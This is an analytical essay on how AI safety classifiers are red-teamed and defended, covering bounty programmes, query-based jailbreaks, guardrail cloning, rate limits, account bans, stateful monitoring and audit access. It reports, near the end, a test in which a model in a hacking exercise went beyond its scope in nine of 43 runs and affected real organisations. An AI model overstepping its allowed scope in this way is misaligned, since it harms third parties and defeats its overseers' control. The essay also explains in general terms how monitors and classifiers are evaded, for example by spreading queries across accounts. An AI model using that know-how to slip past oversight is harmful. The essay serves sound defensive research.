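Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that built the classifiers and paid outsiders to attack them, and from government testers who work with those companies. Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Its tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards on many harmful requests. These matter because making a chemical weapon, for instance, takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them.

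### The first human tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large test, a reward programme. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

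The testers had more information than an ordinary user. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, and for most of the programme it told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six, but when the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, none answered more than five.

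One reported attack appeared to succeed completely only because a software error let testers read a little more of a reply after the classifier had flagged it. The classifier had worked, and hiding its weights could not have protected against a fault elsewhere in the system.

Partial success may be of limited use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a many-step project in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps need detailed answers, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but in the actual test, more than 30 reports acceptably answered the easiest question and only four acceptably answered the hardest.

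The prototype resisted attacks, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the researchers call impractical.

An improved version refused far less, raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But this version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The paper's abstract reports the 0.38% figure alongside 3,000 hours of human testing, but that testing was done on the prototype.

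In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system whose classifiers were meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort, or roughly 11 hours per participant. Nobody got the system to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

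Anthropic argues that a real attacker would have had a harder time. Participants could see both whether the classifier had blocked them and whether an automatic grader had found the answer detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, when normally it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

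Both points are reasonable, but the test was also short. It's unclear whether more entrants would have found universal jailbreaks in a second week. The grader also matters less in cybersecurity, because an attacker can often check an answer by running the code.

### What the successor achieved, and what it cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the older design with three newer ones. Testers again tried to get answers to eight weapons-related questions. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

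| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks requests and replies separately | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a row | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Nobody managed this against the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

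With so few vulnerabilities, the differences are less certain than they look in the table. If the final system had been as weak as the older design, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This assumes the attempts were independent, which is only roughly true because testers learn from their failures. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during the series.

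A reward programme can miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. No paid participant found an attack that made the system with two classifiers in a row answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The clean result for the final system may partly reflect who attacked it and for how long.

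Techniques that get past a classifier can also make the model less capable. When Anthropic tried two techniques of the kind that had worked against the older design, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers found this gap worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop techniques that weaken the model less.

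The final system refused 0.05% of requests when Anthropic ran it on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison is generous because the earlier figure came from a small sample of whole conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a rate of 0.073% for its own version of the older design, which would make the drop about a third. The final system refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate ones but needs much less computation.

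These rates count every refusal, including correct ones, so the share of wrongly refused requests must be lower. But an average over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would be refused much more often than someone asking for a recipe.

### Attackers with more time and skill

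In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that its testers had got past Anthropic's classifiers with about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's with about 800,000, seeing only the classifiers' verdicts. The institute wrote in a note that Anthropic had confirmed the result. On whether ordinary attackers could do the same, it wrote that the work took months of research and development, whereas Anthropic designed its system to resist less skilled people with less time and perhaps fewer queries. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the work. The institute had also used accounts that were exempt from bans.

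Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, reported that they had replicated the decisions of three commercial systems' guardrails with a match rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in query costs. They did not need to recover the classifiers' weights.

The institute's query counts are large for a person typing into a chat window, who would need about 15 months without a break to send 660,000 queries at one a minute. A program can manage that many, so the need for so many queries is a much better defence against a curious amateur than against a well-equipped team.

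### The Fable 5 dispute

One case arose outside a planned test, beginning with Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra classifiers that passed requests for such work to Opus 4.8, so, according to Anthropic, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

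In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outsiders in a reward programme had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around the cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

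Fable 5's safeguards disrupted honest users more than the weapons classifiers had. They covered most requests about biology and chemistry at launch, and on average they intervened in just under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the successor's 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests and because users still got an answer from Opus 4.8 when the safeguards intervened.

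SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers the first public challenge. Shortly after the model's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak.

A second challenge had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had written a report on a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon called government officials about it on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On June 12, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

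At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order under US export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

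The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the method had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

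Some security experts agreed. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, to review Amazon's findings. According to *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026), she wrote that the vulnerability "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model less useful for defence. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that other available models could do similar work and that defenders needed the best tools.

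Officials saw the risk differently. One told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they hadn't passed the bar that Mythos set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this method gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the safeguards as a whole. Opus 4.8 could match what the researchers got from Fable 5, but not everything the classifiers were blocking. A method that unlocked those other abilities would have been far more serious, and the Amazon report didn't establish whether one existed.

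Anthropic then worked with the government to train the new classifier, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the model might still provide information in the remaining cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the method but right about who would be hurt by blocking it. The 99% figure covers only a method Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a different method.

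According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their judgement is hard to reconcile with the view that the original classifiers had failed badly, although the public learned of it through Anthropic, whose safeguards they had tested.

Anthropic reports that the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, despite a wider safety margin. The company found no evidence of a jailbreak at the "critical" level, the highest on a severity scale it drafted after the dispute.

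### What secrecy contributed

None of these tests measured the effect of secrecy directly. To do that, researchers could give one group of testers the classifier's weights and scores, withhold them from a similar group, and compare how long each group took. The chip studies came closer, because El Massad and colleagues attacked the circuits s5378 and s9234 both with and without scan access, though with different programs and hidden gates.

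The successor's results show that design matters when secrecy stays much the same. Testers attacked all four systems through queries, and the number of attempts per high-risk vulnerability rose from about 53,000 to 198,000. The design changed, first with the exchange classifier and later with the probe. Chance may account for part of the increase, but hiding more of the system doesn't explain it.

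Hiding a classifier's confidence score probably makes attacks harder. UK AISI notes that most earlier automated attacks needed more information than a verdict, such as this score. A company that published its scores would let attackers use those methods again. But UK AISI's own testers succeeded without scores, which limits how much protection hiding them can offer.

Hiding the weights made little visible difference in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic describes the Amazon researchers' method as a way of prompting the model, which requires no knowledge of a classifier's internals. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity tasks it meant the classifiers to block and to allow. An outsider can learn from the list where the boundary should be, but not where the classifier makes mistakes.

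### Higher costs and prevention

No published test shows that any classifier prevents an attack, in the sense that nobody can carry it out however hard they try. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and UK AISI reports finding jailbreaks for every model it has tested.

There is much better evidence that classifiers make jailbreaking harder. Before Anthropic added them, 86% of the jailbreak attempts in its own test set succeeded. After it added them, hundreds of people needed days to produce one universal jailbreak. UK AISI says that breaking some companies' safeguards has since come to take more time, effort and expertise. That should stop many people who would otherwise have succeeded with a technique they found online.

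But the cost of finding a jailbreak isn't the same as the cost of using one. Participants in the public test spent about 3,700 hours between them, yet anyone who obtained the winning technique could have tried it in minutes. If finding a technique costs F and using it costs u, then n people who share it pay on average

F/n + u

each. With F at 3,700 hours, u at half an hour and n at 1,000, that comes to 4.2 hours. The first attacker's effort therefore protects the public for only as long as the technique stays private or the company takes to block it. That is partly why Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, even from business customers. It wanted to be able to find new jailbreaks, including attacks spread over many requests.

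## Limits on how many tries an outsider gets

Unlike a chip maker, an AI company can cut an attacker off. It can count the requests that reach its service, compare them with earlier ones and close the account they came from.

A daily limit matters a great deal when an attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries. At 200 requests a day, the 660,000 queries that UK AISI's testers sent to Anthropic's system would take one user 3,300 days, or about nine years. An ordinary attacker could have afforded the queries, which UK AISI estimates cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's, but a ban might have stopped them. The testers' accounts were exempt from bans, but UK AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to one.

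### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given period. It looks only at volume, so it costs users little privacy, but it can't tell an attack from a busy day. If an attack needs Q queries and each of k accounts may send r queries a day, the attack takes at least

Q / (rk) days

An attacker with one account and a limit of 200 requests a day would need the nine years calculated above. But that limit would make the service useless to a business that uses it to answer thousands of customers a day. If the company allowed such a business 10,000 requests a day, an attacker with the same allowance would need only 66 days. A rate limit is therefore most useful where honest customers need few requests.

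### Account bans

A ban depends on what the account has been doing. Suppose a company closes an account after b flagged requests, and its classifier flags a fraction f of what an attacker sends. Each account then lasts for about b/f requests, so an attack that needs Q requests uses up

Qf / b accounts

If b is 100 and f is one half, each account lasts for 200 requests, so 660,000 requests would take 3,300 accounts. Anthropic's best-performing published system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and at that rate an honest user would collect 100 flags only after 200,000 requests. But flags aren't spread evenly across users. If the classifier flagged 5% of a chemistry student's requests, the student would reach the limit after 2,000 requests.

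OpenAI has argued that bans would stop the people most likely to find a universal jailbreak. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), by the end, developing a universal jailbreak for the full system took sophisticated techniques and raised "a large number of moderation flags". OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch anyone who tried this and eventually get them banned.

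That is a plausible prediction, but OpenAI had switched off its banning system for the testers and reports no repeat of the attack with bans switched on. It doesn't say how many flags the testers triggered. Counting flags also misses anything the classifiers never flag. UK AISI found several configuration faults, which OpenAI then fixed, that could let harmful content through without triggering moderation.

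Most bans probably have nothing to do with attacks on classifiers. Anthropic says it closes accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, account creation from a country it doesn't serve, and breaches of its terms of service. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), users may also lose access for circumventing the company's safeguards.

Anthropic publishes the number of bans every six months. The 2025 figures come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 come from 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's July update.

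| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last half-year shown, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Many of the rejected appeals may have come from people who did break the rules, so the figures can't establish 新智元's conclusion that appeals are nearly pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people wrongly than miss one offender.

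Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans in six months, and the true number of mistakes is probably higher. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal, and Anthropic judges the appeals itself. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate that Anthropic overturned appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That estimate may well be too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

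Bans also cost the company money. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company warned tighter restrictions could slow its growth. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to delay banning large customers, though the filing doesn't show that it has done so.

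### Identity checks

A ban does little to stop an attacker who can open a new account in a minute. An identity check, which doesn't examine what users ask, makes accounts harder to replace by tying each one to a real person.

Anthropic was introducing identity checks in April 2026. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a saved comparison of two versions of the company's help page, shows that the checks covered "a few use cases" and that users might have to verify their identity to reach certain capabilities. The page lists the purposes as preventing abuse, enforcing policies and meeting legal obligations. Everyone who wants a capability that requires verification has to give up their anonymity, including people who have never triggered a flag, and the company can then connect their name with what they ask.

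Checking the account holder isn't enough when the account belongs to a service that passes on requests from thousands of other people. To address this, OpenAI has required its review and approval since November 20, 2026, for any service that gives others direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval under this rule.

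### Traffic-level monitoring

Traffic-level monitoring means looking for suspicious patterns across many queries or accounts. UK AISI recommends it because its testers' technique is hard to stop by judging one interaction at a time, and better classifiers alone may not be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI added countermeasures before UK AISI published its results, but UK AISI doesn't report how well these work.

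Companies have found real misuse by looking across accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI banned the cluster. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation, including a website of copied academic work.

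Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment, in which Claude reviews its own conversations, has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. These cases show that monitoring catches some people, but nobody can count the operations it missed.

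To find patterns over time, a company has to keep some record of its users' conversations, and almost all of those users are honest. OpenAI says it monitors "with privacy safeguards in place". By November 2026, the monitoring covered most internal and external uses of the company's models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A false alarm also harms a user's privacy if it leads a human reviewer to read a private conversation.

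### From image classifiers to chatbots

The idea of watching for patterns in queries is older than today's chatbots. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images changed in ways a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers had found it very hard to recognise such an image by itself. Chen and colleagues tried to catch attackers who were still developing one, since the known attacks sent long series of very similar images.

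Their detector keeps a record of each user's recent queries. A neural network E converts every image into a short list of numbers, so that pictures which look alike get similar lists. For a new image x, the detector finds the k most similar earlier images, x₁ to xₖ, and calculates the average distance

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

If d(x) falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the company closes the account. Storing the lists instead of the images takes less space and avoids keeping full copies of what users sent.

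Chen and colleagues measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. This is a sensible measure as long as opening each account requires something like a fee or a valid phone number. In their tests, the detector easily caught the existing attacks and also held up against attackers who knew how it worked.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. It almost certainly would, because an honest user who sent 200 images a day would trigger a false alarm every five days on average, and one alarm is enough to close an account in this scheme.

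*Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries because it cleared its records after each detection. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore continue. *Blacklight*'s own detector instead compared each new query with a database covering all users.

*MalProtect* (2023) tested defences of this kind on classifiers that detect malicious software. Attackers evaded earlier defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, compared with an average of over 70% without monitoring. The highest evasion rate against the paper's own defence was about 18%. However, new defences often do well in their designers' tests, as the 2019 detector did.

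False alarms have remained a problem. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch, and showed how catching more of them trades off against false alarms. A detector that looks for similarity may mistake harmless queries for an attack. For example, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures.

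Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by also checking whether the classifier's scores changed over time as they would during an attacker's search. Their detector had a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading scheme, but even 6% would be far too high for a large service.

These studies tested classifiers for images and software, so their exact figures don't apply to chatbots. Chatbots probably have the same false-alarm problem, though. For example, a business that uses a chatbot to sort insurance claims may send the same instructions thousands of times a day, changing only the claim.

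### What the company can't watch

The pattern is harder to see when an attacker spreads the work over many accounts. Lee and colleagues conclude that such an attacker can get around a defence that examines each account separately. A company can compare traffic across accounts, but searching for similarities among millions of unrelated people creates more opportunities for false alarms. Identity checks help by making extra accounts harder to get.

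Monitoring doesn't protect against attacks prepared elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say their detector can't notice an attack prepared entirely offline and wouldn't be feasible against an attacker who had the classifier's weights. It therefore can't protect open-weight classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

Monitoring also has to be switched on. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often weakly. By mistake, Anthropic went without the advantage that monitoring gives it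 over the chip maker.

### Should the monitoring rules be the secret?

A company could publish how its monitoring works, including how many flags lead to a ban, or keep that secret too. The banning rule is in one respect easier to hide than the classifier, because an attacker may get a verdict from the classifier on every query but learns about the rule only by losing an account. Chen and colleagues suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the ban.

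The rules are also easier to replace than the classifier. A company can instantly change the number of flags that leads to a ban, whereas a new classifier takes time to train. Lee and colleagues go further. They publish their detection method but hide the random choices the detector makes when it compares queries. This is close to what Kerckhoffs wanted, a public system with a small secret that its owner can change.

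Secret rules hurt honest users, who can't tell how close they are to a ban or what they should do differently. A published rule would still provide much of the protection. In the earlier example, an attacker who knew that 100 flags meant a ban would still need 3,300 accounts.

Keeping the classifier's weights private probably matters more than keeping the monitoring rules private. An attacker who had the weights could search for weaknesses on their own computer, where the company couldn't watch and the search wouldn't use up any accounts. Keeping the weights private helps less if outsiders can easily make a good copy, as Yao and colleagues did. But even a good copy may be wrong about the few requests an attacker cares about, and the attacker would have to try those on the real system.

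## What outside testers lose when internals are withheld

An honest outsider testing a classifier from an ordinary account, such as a university researcher, faces the same barriers as an attacker. The researcher can't read the classifier's weights or scores and may be banned for trying to get past it. The researcher also loses a way to find out why the classifier failed and how the company could fix it, which an attacker doesn't need to know.

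A company can reduce this loss without publishing anything by showing the internals to testers it trusts. On September 12, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described doing this with government testers.

### What two companies showed government testers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work with UK AISI and with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's account is mainly about UK AISI's tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. Both companies gave the testers much more than an ordinary user gets:

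| | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI | OpenAI, to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Several prototype classifiers | Prototype safeguard systems |
| Versions with less protection | A range from no protection to full protection | Models with some guardrails removed, and settings with some protections off |
| Documents | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, detailed content policy | Safeguard design, internal policy on biological misuse |
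| Live information | Classifier scores | Written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations |

Testers with an unprotected version of the model can see its unblocked answers and judge whether an answer that slips past a classifier is as useful as it looks. They can switch off one protection at a time to find out which stops the most attacks. They could also read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitor to find cases where it reached the right verdict for a bad reason and might get a similar case wrong.

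UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. Government testers also found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards, which led the company to redesign them instead of just blocking that one technique.

Anthropic says that deeper access let the testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities and that live scores sped up their work. OpenAI says the access made testing more efficient. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says the institute's evaluations benefited from the non-public tools and safeguard details it received. All three had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but the testers were in a good position to know what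 had helped them.

### Whether the same access would help an attacker

If seeing a system's internals speeds up friendly testers, withholding those internals should slow attackers down. OpenAI similarly writes that UK AISI found certain failures that malicious users would find much harder to discover without the same access and expertise.

This is a reasonable inference, but we can't tell from it how much slower an attacker would be. Neither company published a comparison with a similar team that lacked the access, so we don't know how many of UK AISI's reports to OpenAI depended on it. Other help could also account for part of the testers' success. OpenAI's staff met with them about once a week and built special configurations for them to test, Anthropic's staff were in daily contact during critical phases, and OpenAI had switched off its banning system.

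The value of secrecy depends on which internals a company hides, because some would help a tester much more than an attacker. A tester can use a detailed content policy to judge whether a reply counts as a violation, but an attacker only cares whether the reply is useful. A list of known weaknesses, by contrast, could help the attacker more, since the attacker could try any that the company hadn't yet fixed.

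UK AISI later succeeded with verdicts alone, so an expert team can succeed without inside access if it has months to work. That result doesn't show how much sooner the team would have succeeded with the scores.

### Why black-box tests may not be enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers with black-box access, who see only an AI system's inputs and outputs, can't examine it thoroughly. They define an audit as a structured evaluation meant to identify a system's risks and make it more transparent. White-box access includes the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access provides some internal information. Separately, testers may get what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

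One of their objections applies directly to safety classifiers. With black-box access, a tester can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. In the earlier example of two classifiers in a row, the system would catch about 94% of harmful exchanges whether the weaker classifier came first or second. An outsider who measured that rate perfectly still couldn't tell the company which classifier to improve.

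Their second objection is that black-box results depend heavily on which inputs the tester thinks to try. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because a program can use the weights to calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. Casper and colleagues point out that several black-box methods are slow ways to estimate what someone with the weights could calculate directly. White-box searches also find different failures, including some triggered by text that looks like nonsense and that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

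Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect replies and look for flattery, but with access to the activations, the auditor can also check them for signs of the user's politics. If no classifier trained on the activations can tell the two groups apart, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the information might be present in a form the classifier can't detect, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

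In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there will always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Black-box tests also work on any system, regardless of its internals, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The remaining disagreement is about when an auditor needs more access.

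OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiences support testing the whole system. OpenAI found UK AISI's end-to-end tests especially useful because they revealed faults in how it had configured its products. Someone who had studied only the classifier's weights would have missed those faults, as well as the software error in Anthropic's first reward programme.

### What a test without failures shows

A tester's level of access matters most when the tester finds nothing. A working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, however the tester found it. But if every attempt fails, the safeguard may be strong, or the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

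Suppose a classifier misses a fraction ε of some kind of harmful request, and a tester tries n of them at random. The probability that the classifier catches them all is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n. If the classifier catches all of 3,000 random requests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 0.1% of such requests. That still allows up to about 1,000 misses in a million. The tester also learns little about how the classifier would fare against an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random. If all the misses involve one unusual style of writing, an attacker who discovers that style may succeed every time. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

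Testers learn more from the same 3,000 requests if they can see the scores. If the threshold is 0.5 and every request scores above 0.95, the classifier has a wide margin on requests of this kind. If hundreds score 0.51, it only barely caught those. The verdicts would be the same in both cases.

A tester with the kind of access the two companies gave in 2025 can also attack each protection separately. If a skilled team finds nothing despite having the scores, the design documents and the company's help, an equally skilled attacker without those advantages would probably have to search for at least as long to find a weakness. A black-box tester can't give the same reassurance, because some attackers may know more than the tester did.

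Full access to the weights allows the strongest searches, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove there is nothing to find. The chip attacker could sometimes get such a proof, because a model checker could analyse the whole circuit. Researchers have worked out in detail how neural networks carry out some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe extending this to larger systems as an open challenge.

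| Access | What a tester can conclude after finding no failure | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account, with verdicts only | Failures are rare among requests like those tested | The classifier may fail on other requests, or may have only just caught these |
| Scores, design documents and versions with protections off | The classifier has a measurable margin, and each protection the team tested separately held up | A search using the weights might find a failure |
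| Full access to the weights | Stronger searches failed too, and the auditor may be able to rule out some kinds of failure | The search may have missed something, or the company may have set up the product wrongly |

Testers can also underestimate a flaw they have already found, and so report that a system is safer than it is. In July 2025 CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks on a computer. It found two vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, CAISI developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

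An audit report should therefore state what access the testers had as well as what they found, as Casper and colleagues also recommend. "No universal jailbreak found" means little unless readers know whether the testers had the classifier's weights or only its verdicts, and how long they searched.

### Leaks and other risks of deeper access

One objection to deeper access is that testers might leak what they learn. A leak could give competitors a company's trade secrets and give attackers a copy of a classifier to study in private.

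Casper and colleagues reply that testers can examine a model without taking it away. A company could let them run their own analyses on its servers through an interface that withholds the weights, or invite them to work in a secure room on its premises. They compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and professional rules can add protection, as they do for financial auditors, who also see confidential information.

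These arrangements don't remove the risk entirely. Casper and colleagues note that an interface might hide the weights but return other numbers that a tester could use to reconstruct them. They describe designing a secure and flexible interface as an open area of research.

But companies already accept a similar risk from their own staff. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to take knowledge to a competitor, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers. If a company trusts hundreds of employees with a secret, fear of leaks is a weak reason to refuse access to a handful of vetted testers under similar rules, though it is a stronger reason not to give access to everyone who asks.

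Giving outside testers more access carries risks besides leaks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The usual cyber safeguards were off, and UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Testers have to remove a safeguard at some point to learn what it prevents, so this kind of access needs strong containment as well as confidentiality.

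### Who chooses the testers

A company that decides who sees its internals also decides who can check its claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how some outsiders run their own tests, others review the company's methods, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their field and report how useful it was.

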